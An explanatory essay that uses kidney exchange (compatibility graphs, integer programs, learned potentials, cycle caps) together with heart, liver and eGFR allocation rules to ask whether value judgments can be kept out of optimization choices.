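# Can value judgments be separated from optimization choices?

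## How a kidney exchange becomes an optimization problem

In a kidney exchange, patients with kidney failure trade donors. Each patient brings someone, often a spouse or relative, who is willing to give a kidney that the patient's body would reject. The exchange looks for groups of these pairs in which every patient can receive a kidney from another patient's donor. Large exchanges use software for this, running it at regular intervals on everyone enrolled at the time. A committee of clinicians and officials states what the software should aim for, and engineers build the procedure that finds the best set of trades.

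Kidney exchange is a good case for examining whether the committee makes all the value judgments in such a scheme and the engineers' work is purely technical. The whole decision fits into a few lines of mathematics, and every symbol in them affects which patients gain or lose. The same question arises for AI systems such as language models, where people also state what they want and leave a training procedure to find behaviour that fits.

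### Why a willing donor may be incompatible

Around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with their intended recipient, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Some of these donors have the wrong blood type. Blood can carry the A antigen, the B antigen, both (type AB) or neither (type O), and a patient cannot take a kidney from a donor whose blood carries an antigen that the patient's blood lacks. Type O donors can therefore give to anyone, while type O patients can take only from type O donors. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) uses approximate US shares of 44% type O, 42% A, 10% B and 4% AB. Going by blood type alone, a type A patient could take a kidney from 86% of these donors and a type O patient from 44%.

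Type O patients face worse odds than that inside an exchange. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004) pointed out in *Kidney Exchange* that a type O donor can give directly to the intended patient unless their tissue types are incompatible. Most type O donors therefore never need an exchange.

Tissue type is the other obstacle. Human cells carry proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA), and a patient who has antibodies against a donor's HLA will reject that donor's kidney at once. Pregnancy can produce these antibodies. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) notes that a woman who has had a child with her prospective donor is more likely to be incompatible with him. Laboratories test for the antibodies before surgery with a crossmatch, and a positive result usually rules out the transplant.

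A highly sensitized patient is one whose immune system would reject kidneys from most donors. American programmes measure sensitization with the calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA), a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of donors whose tissue the patient would reject. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, a 2015 policy proposal by Woodbury and Stewart, stresses how much the upper end of the scale matters. A patient at 80 can take a kidney from 20% of donors and a patient at 98 from about 2%, yet both count as highly sensitized under the older cut-off of 80. The cut-off is a convention, and *Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2020) reports that by 2020 most programmes reserved the label for scores above 95 or even 98.

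Dickerson and colleagues report that about 17% of adults waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor were highly sensitized, compared with roughly 60% of patients in the US national exchange. The exchange's share is higher partly because hospitals often keep their easy-to-match pairs to swap internally and send the hard-to-match pairs to the national exchange.

### Cycles and chains

The simplest remedy is a swap between two pairs, in which each donor gives to the other's patient. With three pairs, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third, and the third donor to the first. Any closed loop of this kind is called a cycle. In a cycle, nobody gives a kidney unless their own patient gets one, which is what donors care about most. Most programmes cap the number of pairs in a cycle, often at three, because all the operations in a cycle have to happen at the same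 time.

A chain starts instead with a donor who has no paired patient and is willing to give to a stranger. That donor gives to a patient in one pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys or waits to start another chain. Because each patient receives a kidney before their paired donor gives one, the operations can be spread over weeks or months.

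When Roth and colleagues published their paper in 2004, doctors had carried out a handful of swaps, but the United States had no national system or even a registry for arranging them. The paper adapted methods that economists had devised for allocating houses and college rooms. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran the country's organ allocation, opened a national pilot exchange in October 2010. *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Gauntt and Toll, 2022) reports 366 transplants in the pilot's first ten years. Other US exchanges arrange more transplants, and Ashlagi and Roth attribute well over 1,000 American transplants to kidney exchange in 2019 alone. The UNOS programme matters here because it publishes its rules.

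### The compatibility graph and the integer program

The standard model represents patient-donor pairs as points in a compatibility graph. An arrow runs from pair $u$ to pair $v$ when the donor in $u$ could give a kidney to the patient in $v$. A cycle of donations corresponds to a cycle in the graph, which is a path that follows the arrows back to its starting point without passing through any pair twice.

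Each arrow has a weight, a number for how much that transplant counts. If every weight is 1, the weight of a cycle is the number of transplants in it. Real programmes often use weights that reflect more than the number of transplants. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), the rulebook of the network for which UNOS ran the pilot, gives every match 100 points, plus further points from a table. For example, a match earns another 150 points if the patient once donated an organ, or another 1,250 if the patient's CPRA is 98.

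A match, in the sense of a complete plan for one run of the software, is a set of cycles and chains that share no pair. Finding the best one is an integer program, a maximization problem whose unknowns have to be whole numbers. Leave chains aside for a moment and let $C$ be the list of all cycles that the programme permits. For each cycle $c$ on the list, let $w_c$ be the sum of the weights on its arrows, and let $x_c$ be a switch that equals 1 if the programme selects the cycle and 0 if it does not. The program is then

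$$\max \sum_{c \in C} w_c\, x_c$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in C:\; v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\} \ \text{ for every cycle } c.$$

In words, the problem is to choose cycles with the largest possible total weight, using each pair at most once. The top line is the objective function, which gives each possible outcome the number to be maximized. The constraint below it is needed because a donor has one kidney to give and a patient needs only one. The requirement that donors give only if their patients receive needs no separate line, because every cycle on the list already meets it. Chains can be included by giving each permitted chain its own switch and weight, and extending the "at most once" rule to the unpaired donors who start them.

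The program is hard to solve because the list of possible cycles is so long. Abraham and colleagues found that a pool of 5,000 patients can contain as many as 400 million cycles of two or three pairs, and a standard commercial solver ran out of memory on pools of 1,000. Their own method, column generation, solves the program for a small sample of cycles, adds missing cycles that could improve the result, and repeats until none remain. The solution may still select a fraction of a cycle, which can't be carried out, so a further search finds one that uses only whole cycles. With these steps they handled pools of 10,000 patients and could prove that no better match existed.

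The problem is NP-hard when the limit on cycle length is three pairs or more, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The researchers still insisted on an exact answer rather than a quick approximation, and their first reason was that "any loss of optimality could lead to unnecessary patient deaths".

### A four-pair example

A very small pool is enough to show what the program has to decide. Take four pairs, numbered 1 to 4, with five arrows:

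- 1 → 2
- 2 → 1
- 2 → 3
- 3 → 4
- 4 → 2

Donor 1 can give only to patient 2, donor 2 can give to patient 1 or patient 3, donor 3 can give only to patient 4, and donor 4 can give only to patient 2. There are no unpaired donors, so there are no chains.

The graph contains exactly two cycles. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, which gives the cycle (1,2). Pairs 2, 3 and 4 can trade in a loop, which gives (2,3,4). Pair 1 cannot take part in anything larger, since its only arrow out leads to pair 2 and its only arrow in comes from pair 2. Writing $w_{uv}$ for the weight of the arrow from $u$ to $v$, and supposing that both cycles are on the permitted list, the program becomes

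$$\max\ (w_{12}+w_{21})\,x_{(1,2)} + (w_{23}+w_{34}+w_{42})\,x_{(2,3,4)}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{(1,2)} + x_{(2,3,4)} \le 1, \qquad x_{(1,2)},\, x_{(2,3,4)} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Pair 2 belongs to both cycles but can be used only once, so there are three possible matches: the first cycle, the second cycle, or nothing. Patient 2 gets a kidney in either cycle, from donor 1 in one and donor 4 in the other. Where donor 2's kidney goes determines whether patient 1 or patients 3 and 4 get transplants, and the arrows don't show which option to choose.

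### Specification, optimization and the separation claim

A *specification* is a statement of what a system should achieve, including its goal and the limits it must respect. *Optimization* is the procedure that searches for the outcome or behaviour that scores best under a specification. In the program above, the objective function and constraints are part of the specification, and column generation is part of the optimization.

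The *separation claim* holds that all value judgments can be placed in the specification, leaving optimization a purely technical matter. If it is true, once patients, doctors and the public have agreed on a table of points and a list of limits, they can safely leave the rest to engineers. Otherwise, some decisions about who receives a kidney are made during optimization, where nobody thinks to look for them.

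To test the claim, we need to define a harmless technical choice. We call a technical choice *neutral* if, given the specification, it leaves every affected person's chances unchanged. For example, replacing a slow exact solver with a fast exact one is neutral when one match scores higher than all the others, because both solvers return that match.

Some parts of the program are easy to classify as goals or engineering. The weights look like goals. Somebody had to judge that a past organ donor's generosity should count, and that it should count for 150 extra points, because no measurement could establish either. The size of column generation's starting sample looks purely like engineering, at least as long as the search runs to a proven optimum.

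The list of permitted cycles determines which matches the program can consider, though it looks like a logistical matter of operating rooms and surgical teams. The arrows also depend partly on decisions, even though they look like medical facts. Ashlagi and Roth describe how hospitals set their own thresholds for how strong an antibody must be before it counts, because nobody can yet predict crossmatch results accurately. A strict threshold spares a hospital's patients some failed matches, but it also means fewer arrows point to them, so they appear in fewer cycles.

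Representing each pair as one point is also a choice. Some patients have two willing donors, and existing models typically let such a patient list both but use at most one. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if both may donate, with one taking part in a cycle while the other starts a chain. In one example, this raises the number of patients who receive a kidney from three to four. The fourth patient has no donor and could not have received a kidney in a standard model limited to cycles.

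The border between value judgments and optimization can also move while the formula stays the same. In the US programme, a committee sets the points and the software maximizes their total, which is close to the separation claim put into practice. Woodbury and Stewart record that the group redesigning the points considered an alternative in which the committee would state only high-level goals, and a computer would learn from data which points best served them, updating the numbers as the pool changed. The group postponed the idea because it wanted more time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and had not yet worked out how to write a policy that would fully explain to patients how the system ranked them. The 1,250 points for a CPRA of 98 therefore remain part of the specification, open to public comment and a board vote, whereas the alternative would have made that number a product of optimization.

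## Turning a stated goal into something a computer can maximize

The UNOS group that revised the priority points in 2015 put off the idea of letting a computer derive them from a broad goal. That same year, the computer scientists Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) published a design for such a system in *FutureMatch*. They proposed that experts choose only a high-level objective, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. The software then learns from data how to express that objective as a weight on every arrow in the compatibility graph. It also learns the "means" of reaching the objective as patients and donors come and go, a task "that humans handle poorly" in their experience.

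That experience came from the UNOS exchange itself. *Better Matching Markets via Data and Optimization* (Dickerson, 2016) reports that the exchange used the researchers' algorithms and software to match donors and patients twice a week. *Efficient, Ethical, & Fair Matching Market Design via Optimization* (Dickerson, 2018), a set of lectures, points out that the word "best" leaves open whether the exchange should maximize matches now or over time, whether it should count planned matches or completed transplants, and which patients should get priority. The lectures ask for "humans in the loop at a high level" to settle these questions before computer science handles the implementation, which is about as strong a separation of value judgments from optimization as anyone has tried to build.

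The case for dividing the work this way starts from experts' tendency to combine goals with forecasts. In an example from Webster's (2018) course slides on the paper, *FutureMatch*, an expert says that the exchange should increase total matches by favouring highly sensitized patients, because they will be hard to match in the future. The goal is more matches, and the forecast is that this priority will help produce them. If the forecast is wrong, the priority works against the goal. Another expert might want the same priority because hard-to-match patients deserve help, whatever the effect on total matches. That view doesn't depend on a forecast. Either reason could lie behind a line in the UNOS points table. Under FutureMatch, the second expert has to ask for the priority openly, as part of the objective, while the first can leave the forecasting to a simulator.

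### From an objective to weights

Dickerson and Sandholm tested three objectives:

- MaxCard maximizes the number of patients who get a kidney.
- MaxCard-Fair does the same but gives extra weight to "marginalized" patients, such as the highly sensitized. A transplant for one of them counts $1+\beta$ times as much as any other, and the tests used values of $\beta$ from 1 to 5.
- MaxLife maximizes the total time that transplanted kidneys last.

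Each objective came in two versions. One assumes every planned transplant goes ahead, and the other uses expected results, allowing for plans that fall through.

MaxCard needs no learning at this stage because every arrow gets a weight of 1. MaxCard-Fair needs a definition of "marginalized" and a value for $\beta$, and medical records contain neither. Only MaxLife relies heavily on data. Webster describes the procedure, which used records of 75,264 living-donor transplants in the United States between November 1987 and June 2013. About a quarter of the kidneys had failed. The records showed no failure for the rest, so nobody knew how long those would last.

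A standard statistical tool for incomplete records of this kind is the Cox proportional hazards model. It assumes that every kidney faces some baseline risk of failure at each moment after surgery, $h_0(t)$, and that the characteristics of patient and donor multiply this risk by a constant factor:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\,b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

Here the $x$'s are the characteristics and the $b$'s are numbers the software fits to the records. The characteristics included the patient's age, the difference between the donor's age and the patient's, blood-type compatibility and how well their HLA proteins matched. Each extra unit of mismatch on a protein group called HLA-DR multiplied the risk by 1.087, so two units raised it by about 18%. The researchers dropped another group, HLA-B, because it had no significant effect. Arrows with a lower predicted risk then received higher weights.

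This is ordinary statistics and follows from the objective, but it also settles some questions the experts may not have noticed they were answering. The formula includes the patient's age, so a committee that asks for long-lasting kidneys has allowed age to affect priority, even if it never discussed age. The formula also includes tissue match, which helps patients whose tissue types are common among donors.

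The objective also counts how long the kidney lasts without considering how long the patient would survive without it. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. The first would keep it for twelve years but would survive eight years without it, while the second would keep it for nine years but would otherwise die within one. MaxLife ranks the first patient higher. A formula that counts years gained ranks the second higher, because that patient gains eight years rather than four. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "get the most life out of each organ", and no amount of transplant data can show which one the committee meant.

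Weights can also come from people's judgments instead of medical outcomes. Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, asked participants which patient attributes should count, had them compare pairs of patient profiles, and estimated weights from their answers. In simulations, the weights changed which kinds of patients got kidneys, compared with giving nobody priority. The order in which the weights ranked the profiles mattered much more than their precise values. Choosing 0.6 rather than 0.7 for a weight therefore matters little if the ranking stays the same, but the choice between two readings of a goal still matters when they put patients in opposite orders, as with the twelve-year and nine-year kidneys.

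### Potentials

The second half of FutureMatch deals with matching over time. Ordinary matching software is myopic, meaning it finds the best match for the people enrolled today and ignores who may arrive next week. An exchange that always does this can use up its most useful donors on matches it could have made without them.

Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm had proposed a remedy in 2012, in *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*. They gave each element of the graph a *potential*, a number estimating how much that element could contribute later if the exchange held on to it. The software still solves one match at a time, but it subtracts the potentials of everything that the match uses up. In the version that Dickerson's 2018 lectures describe, for an objective where every transplant counts as 1, the arrow from $u$ to $v$ gets the weight

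$$w'_{uv} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_u + P_v).$$

Each pair in a cycle has one outgoing arrow and one incoming arrow, and half of the pair's potential is subtracted from the weight of each. The weight of a cycle is therefore the number of transplants minus the sum of its pairs' potentials.

The four-pair pool from the previous section shows what this can do. Without potentials, the loop through pairs 2, 3 and 4 beats the swap between pairs 1 and 2 by three transplants to two. With them, the two options score

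$$\text{swap: } 2 - P_1 - P_2, \qquad \text{loop: } 3 - P_2 - P_3 - P_4.$$

Pair 2 takes part either way, so its potential doesn't affect the comparison. The software picks the swap whenever $P_3 + P_4 - P_1$ exceeds 1. Suppose many future patients could use the donors in pairs 3 and 4, and these pairs have potentials of 0.7 each, while pair 1 has a potential of 0.1. The software then picks the swap. Patient 1 gets a kidney today, and patients 3 and 4 wait because the exchange expects to do more with their donors later.

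The lectures give a starker example, in which an unpaired donor with type O blood has a potential of 2.1 because such a donor may start a long chain. A pair with a type O patient and a type AB donor has a potential of only 0.1, since the donor can give only to type AB patients. The arrow from the unpaired donor to the pair gets a weight of $1 - 0.5\,(2.1 + 0.1) = -0.1$. Myopic matching would count this transplant as 1, but it now counts as slightly worse than no transplant, so the software will arrange it only as part of a chain long enough to offset the negative weight.

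FutureMatch learns these potentials automatically. It sorts participants by blood type into 16 kinds of pair and 4 kinds of unpaired donor, with one potential for each of the 20 kinds. A general-purpose search program called SMAC proposes a set of potentials, runs a simulated exchange with them, measures how well the exchange does on the experts' objective, and proposes a better set. The simulator draws on data from real UNOS participants. Dickerson stresses in lectures that the simulated pool has to look like the real one, and the UNOS pool had changed a good deal since its first match run.

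There is a good argument that learning potentials is a purely technical job, although somebody still has to decide how far ahead to look. If the experts asked for the most transplants over time, they asked for an exchange that sometimes makes one patient wait so that more patients benefit later. Using the potentials achieves this better than following a person's hunches would. The tests ran for 24 weekly rounds, and over a shorter period there would be less reason to hold a donor back. Grouping people by blood type also matters, because two type O patients with type A donors share the same potential even if one could accept half of all donors' kidneys and the other almost none.

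The 2012 paper compared potentials on increasingly large elements, from single pairs to arrows, cycles and the entire graph. Potentials on the entire graph would give the true optimum, but the number to learn grows enormously as the elements get larger. Any system that can run in practice uses a coarser grouping, and the choice of grouping affects which patients the software treats as interchangeable.

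### What the tests found

The researchers sampled 140 random pools from UNOS data for each configuration. They compared FutureMatch with a myopic baseline that also ignored the chance that a planned transplant would fail. In the example Webster highlights, the median gain for pools of 500 was three matches, which was small but statistically significant.

More surprisingly, FutureMatch produced more transplants than myopic matching designed only to maximize that number, even when FutureMatch's objective enforced equity at the expense of the total. An exchange could give extra weight to marginalized patients and still complete more transplants than before.

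This is good news for a committee that fears having to trade one aim against the other, but equity weighting can still reduce the total number of transplants. FutureMatch looked ahead and allowed for failures, and the baseline did neither. Those two features added more transplants than the equity weighting took away. Isolating the weighting's effect requires a comparison with a version of FutureMatch that looks ahead, allows for failures and aims only at the total. Dickerson's lectures describe the remaining choices. Some settings raise total transplants a lot with a much smaller loss for marginalized patients, others help marginalized patients a lot with little or no loss in the total, and some do better on both counts. The best setting depends on who is in the pool.

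Webster also concludes that FutureMatch needs special weighting to avoid a bias toward patients who are not marginalized. This somewhat complicates the idea that experts can set the goal first and engineers can then optimize for it. Suppose a committee asks for the most transplants over time, believing that this goal favours no one in particular. Once the software gets good at pursuing it, hard-to-match patients may fall behind. The committee could prevent this by choosing MaxCard-Fair, but it would see no reason to change the goal until it knew how the optimization affected those patients.

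In practice, people do seem to have moved back and forth between choosing a goal and optimizing for it. By 2018, according to Dickerson's lectures, UNOS was using FutureMatch for policy recommendations, so people could see its results before deciding on the rules. Dickerson also warns in the lectures that optimization "may be inflexible in hard-to-understand ways" for humans. Simulating a goal before adopting it seems a sensible response, and it gives engineers a part in choosing the goal, since they decide which simulations the committee sees.

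### Near-optimal hearts

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea of potentials to hearts from deceased donors, which surgeons have to transplant within hours. The software must pick a patient as soon as a heart becomes available, and it cannot reverse the decision.

A small example in the paper shows what goes wrong with myopic matching. Patient 1 has type AB blood and can accept a heart from anyone, while patient 2 has type O blood and needs a type O heart. A type O heart arrives first, and a myopic policy gives it to patient 1, who would benefit slightly more. The next heart is type A, which patient 2 can't use, so the hospital discards it and the total benefit is 10. A far-sighted policy gives the first heart to patient 2 and the second to patient 1, for a total of 19.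 The far-sighted policy would still be better if patient 2 gained only a tiny amount.

To decide, the software scores each compatible patient $p$ for an arriving heart $d$ and picks the highest score:

$$Q(d,p) = U(d,p) - P(d,p,\text{waiting list}).$$

$U$ is the immediate benefit and $P$ is the potential, a penalty for taking that patient off the list now. The penalty is high for a patient who will probably get other good offers and low for one who may not. FutureMatch had 20 fixed potentials, but here a neural network calculates the potential from 34 facts about the patient, the heart and the current state of the waiting list.

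Zilberstein and colleagues also trained the potentials in a new way. Using past records, they worked out which patient should have received each heart if every future donor and every change in patients' health had been known in advance. They then trained the potentials to reproduce those choices without that foresight. For training, they rearranged the timing of events from the first three months of 2019 to produce many plausible variants. For testing, they used the real sequence of events from April to December.

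The objective was "population life years gained". For each transplant, this is the patient's predicted survival with the new heart minus their predicted survival on the waiting list, so it avoids the gap in MaxLife. The averages per month were:

| Policy | Life years gained per month | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | 1,422 | 41% |
| Proposed US scoring system, with optimized weights | 2,354 | 68% |
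| Myopic matching on life years gained | 3,280 | 94% |
| Matching with neural-network potentials | 3,302 | 95% |
| Perfect foresight (the upper bound) | 3,475 | 100% |

The paper's best policy reaches 95% of what perfect foresight would achieve, which the paper calls near-optimal, but myopic matching alone reaches 94%. Switching from the current rules to myopic matching on life years adds about 1,858 life years a month. The potentials add another 22 a month, which the paper equates to dozens of extra successful transplants a year. Almost 99% of the total improvement therefore comes from deciding to maximize predicted life years directly, and about 1% comes from looking ahead.

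The current US rules rank patients in six tiers of urgency, mainly to prevent deaths among the sickest, but this comparison scores them on life years, which they were never meant to maximize. The simulator also calculated life years using the same kind of survival predictions that the myopic and potential-based policies maximized, and it assumed that hospitals accept every heart they are offered. The 1,858 life years are best read as an estimate, based on one set of predictions, of how far apart the two goals are.

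Zilberstein and colleagues write, "Our framework is agnostic to the underlying utility function", and they do not insist that total life years is the most appropriate objective. A committee could raise the weights of disadvantaged patients, or engineers could train the potentials on a version of perfect foresight that has to obey a fairness rule. This seems right as a description of the software, and it is the strongest point in favour of the separation claim, because the same learning method works for many goals and a committee can change its goal without asking the engineers to start again.

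The committee would still want to look at the output, because the goal "maximize life years gained" does not specify how many patients will die waiting or how outcomes will differ by blood type. Under every policy, type AB patients had the highest transplant rates, while type O patients had the lowest and the greatest risk of dying on the list. Blood-type compatibility explains part of this, but policy affects the size of the gaps. The proposed scoring system greatly reduced deaths among type AB patients, but types A and B had higher death rates. The potentials spread transplants more evenly across those three groups, but type O patients remained worst off. In the life-years objective's favor, the policy with perfect foresight also had the lowest death rate on the waiting list.

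### Five years of benefit from a liver

The heart policies have so far run only in simulation. The United Kingdom put a similar objective into practice for livers in March 2018, when NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation there, began ranking many adult patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, the software uses 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor to make two predictions, one of the patient's survival with this liver and one without it. The score is the difference over the next five years:

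$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 \big[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\big]\,dt,$$

where $S(t)$ is the predicted probability of being alive after $t$ years. Each integral is the expected number of years lived out of the next five, so the score is the number of those years that the transplant would add.

The integral's upper limit of five years looks like a statistical setting, and there are statistical reasons for it. Doctors can check five-year predictions against recent patients, whereas thirty-year predictions would rely on people who had surgery decades ago, when medicine was very different. Critics say the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage, and a made-up example shows how it could.

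Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a liver transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 2 without and 4.2 with. If the score is the number of years gained within that five-year limit, the younger patient scores 1.2 and the older one 2.2, so the liver goes to the older patient. Without the limit, the 30-year-old might live 6 years without the transplant and 20 with it, and the 65-year-old 2.5 without and 10 with. The younger patient would then gain 14 years and the older one 7.5, so the liver would go to the younger patient.

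The five-year limit disadvantages younger patients whom the model expects to survive a few years despite serious illness, because most of their gain would come after the cut-off, and the formula doesn't count gains after that point. But a young patient who would otherwise die within weeks scores very high, because they stand to gain nearly the full five years.

There is also a reasonable case for favoring the older patient, who is in more immediate danger. Some people also think that a public health service should not rank patients by how many decades they have left. Deaths on the waiting list fell after the new scheme began, as one would expect from a score that concentrates on the next few years. But survival data can't resolve the disagreement about whether a sixth year of life should count. An instruction to maximize the benefit of each transplant is equally consistent with a five-year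 horizon and a thirty-year one, and the choice between them can decide who gets the liver.

### A race coefficient in a kidney formula

The contested number in the liver score is at least part of the objective. A value judgment can also enter earlier, in a measurement that people accept as given when they write the objective.

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually calculate an estimate, called the eGFR, from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their data had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Because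 the aim was to predict that function from the available data, including race looked like a technical improvement.

The estimate matters for transplants because adults in the United States can start building up waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney once their filtration rate drops to 20 or they begin dialysis. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney. If a Black patient's estimate would have been 18 without the race step, the equation raised it to 20.9, which was too high to start building up waiting time. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 to qualify, so a Black patient losing two units a year would begin waiting roughly sixteen months later than a white patient with the same age, sex and blood test.

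Black patients waited longer because an equation built for one purpose was joined to a threshold built for another. No committee had decided that they should, and neither the rule about waiting time nor the points for each year on the list mentioned race. Small average errors may be enough for general prediction, but on a waiting list the direction of the error matters too. An estimate that is too high keeps a sick person from building up time, and one that is too low lets somebody start early. Using the regression coefficient therefore raised moral questions about how to weigh those two mistakes against each other, and whether a group average should affect an individual's place in the queue at all.

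In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that leaves race out. Removing race changed how errors are distributed between Black patients and everyone else, but did not eliminate them. The following year OPTN, the US transplant network, stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates to qualify patients for waiting time.

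From January 2023, OPTN gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation, and to apply for earlier starting dates. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had been credited with more waiting time, about two years on average.

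## Limits on the length of cycles and chains

The integer program's list of permitted cycles depends mainly on the *cycle cap*, the largest number of pairs allowed in one cycle. Many programmes also limit the length of chains. Changing either limit can change who gets a kidney, even when the goal stays the same.

### Why chains can run longer than cycles

Suppose three pairs trade in a cycle and the hospitals operate on different days. On Monday the first donor gives a kidney to the second patient. On Tuesday the second donor backs out. The third patient gets nothing, so the third donor has no reason to give to the first patient. The first pair has given up a kidney without receiving one, and has no donor left to trade. Nobody can hold the second donor to the deal, because contracting for an organ is illegal in most countries, as Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012) note in *Optimizing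 Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains*.

Doing all the operations in a cycle at once prevents this, but each pair then needs two operating rooms and two surgical teams, one for the kidney removal and one for the transplant. A two-way swap needs four of each, and a four-way cycle needs eight.

Long cycles also fall through more often. If one crossmatch comes back positive or one person gets sick, the whole cycle is cancelled. If each planned transplant has a 90% chance of passing its final checks, 81% of two-way swaps go ahead but only 66% of four-way cycles do.

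Chains avoid the worst outcome because patients receive a transplant before their donors give. If a donor backs out, the patients further along lose a transplant they were hoping for, but they still have their donors and can try again. Barkel and colleagues describe an early chain of ten transplants that took eight months. An early exchange program in New England did only simultaneous exchanges of two or three transplants, and it arranged 83 transplants in seven years. Ashlagi and Roth attribute the low total partly to the lack of longer chains.

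### The four-pair pool under two caps

In the four-pair pool from the first section, pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and pairs 2, 3 and 4 can trade in a loop. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) analyse the same pool in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*. If the only goal is to maximise the number of transplants, every arrow has a weight of 1.

With a cap of two, the only permitted cycle is the swap, so the software selects it. Patients 1 and 2 get kidneys, and patients 3 and 4 get nothing. With a cap of three, the loop is also permitted, and the software selects it instead because it gives three transplants rather than two. Patients 2, 3 and 4 get kidneys, and patient 1 gets nothing. Raising the cap adds a transplant, but patient 1 loses a guaranteed place in the match even though that patient's health, donor and priority have not changed.

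This can't happen when a programme allows only swaps. In that case, any pair that could take part in some swap belongs to at least one of the matches with the most transplants, so the goal never rules that pair out completely. Once three-way cycles are allowed, it can. Chang and colleagues work out how much it could cost to include such a pair anyway. If the cap is $L$, the best match that includes the pair has at most

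$$(L-1)^2 - 1$$

fewer transplants than the best match overall. This comes to zero for a cap of two, three for a cap of three and eight for a cap of four. The real cost is often lower. In the four-pair pool it is one transplant, and in about half of the 25 larger pools that the researchers tested, giving up at most one transplant was enough to give some chance to every pair that fitted into any two-way or three-way cycle.

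Raising the cap creates a new conflict between the total and the interests of particular patients. This isn't an argument for allowing only swaps, since patients 3 and 4 have no chance under that rule.

### Who depends on longer exchanges

Three-way cycles add a lot of transplants. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, in *Efficient Kidney Exchange* (2007), simulated pools using national data on American patients. In pools of 100 pairs, two-way swaps alone matched about 50 patients on average, and allowing three-way cycles as well raised that to about 60. Allowing cycles of any length added less than one more patient.

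Part of the gain comes from using type O donors better. Suppose a type B patient has a type O donor. In a swap, that donor's kidney makes two transplants possible. In a three-way cycle, the type O donor can give to a type O patient, whose type A donor gives to a type A patient, whose type B donor gives to the original type B patient.

The other part concerns highly sensitized patients, who rarely fit into a swap. Suppose that in a pool of 100 pairs, the patient in pair A can accept a kidney only from the donor in pair B. A swap is possible only if A's donor also suits B's patient. If each donor suits 20% of the other patients, the chance of this is 20%. A three-way cycle needs a third pair whose patient can accept a kidney from A's donor and whose donor suits B's patient. Any one pair has only a 4% chance of meeting both conditions, but there are 98 other pairs, so the chance that at least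 one of them does is about 98%.

Real pools are harder than this because many of the other patients are highly sensitized too. *The Need for (long) Chains in Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi, Gamarnik and Roth, 2011) used records from working exchanges to find the largest possible match under different caps. In the larger of the two pools below, about 80% of patients were highly sensitized. The last two rows add one unpaired donor, chosen at random from the data.

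| Exchanges allowed | Matched in a pool of 251 pairs | Matched in a pool of 74 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 22 | 0 |
| Cycles of up to three | 42 | 3 |
| Cycles of up to four | 45 | 4 |
| Cycles of any length | 51 | 4 |
| Cycles of up to three, and a chain of up to five | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| Cycles of up to three, and a chain of any length | 54.5 | 7.5 |

In the smaller pool, a programme that allowed only swaps would have helped nobody. In the larger one, moving from swaps to three-way cycles nearly doubled the number of patients matched. Adding one unpaired donor with no limit on the chain matched about 12 more, but capping that chain at five cut the gain by more than half.

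Chang and colleagues found a smaller but still large effect in more recent data from the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American exchange. Without chains, the average number matched in pools of 200 pairs rose from 35 with swaps to 47 with three-way cycles. They also simulated 25 months of arrivals, using the US transplant network's priority points. Allowing three-way cycles raised the number of patients matched from about 1,240 to 1,530 and cut the average wait of those matched from 3.7 months to 2.9.

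### Do long chains matter?

Several mathematical results suggest that long exchanges should add almost nothing. Roth and colleagues proved that if blood type is the only obstacle between patients and other people's donors, a large pool never needs cycles of more than four pairs. Because there are only four blood types, any longer cycle contains two patients of the same type. Each could take the kidney meant for the other, so the pairs can be rearranged into shorter cycles without leaving anyone out.

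Dickerson and colleagues extended this work to chains. They proved that in a large enough random pool, chains of more than three transplants almost certainly add nothing, even if tissue type rules out some of the matches that blood type allows. But they found that in the June and July 2011 runs of the US national exchange, which used their software, the number of patients matched kept rising until the chain cap reached nine in one month and ten in the other. With long chains, the software could match 1.8 times as many patients in June as with three-way cycles alone, and 2.6 times as many in July.

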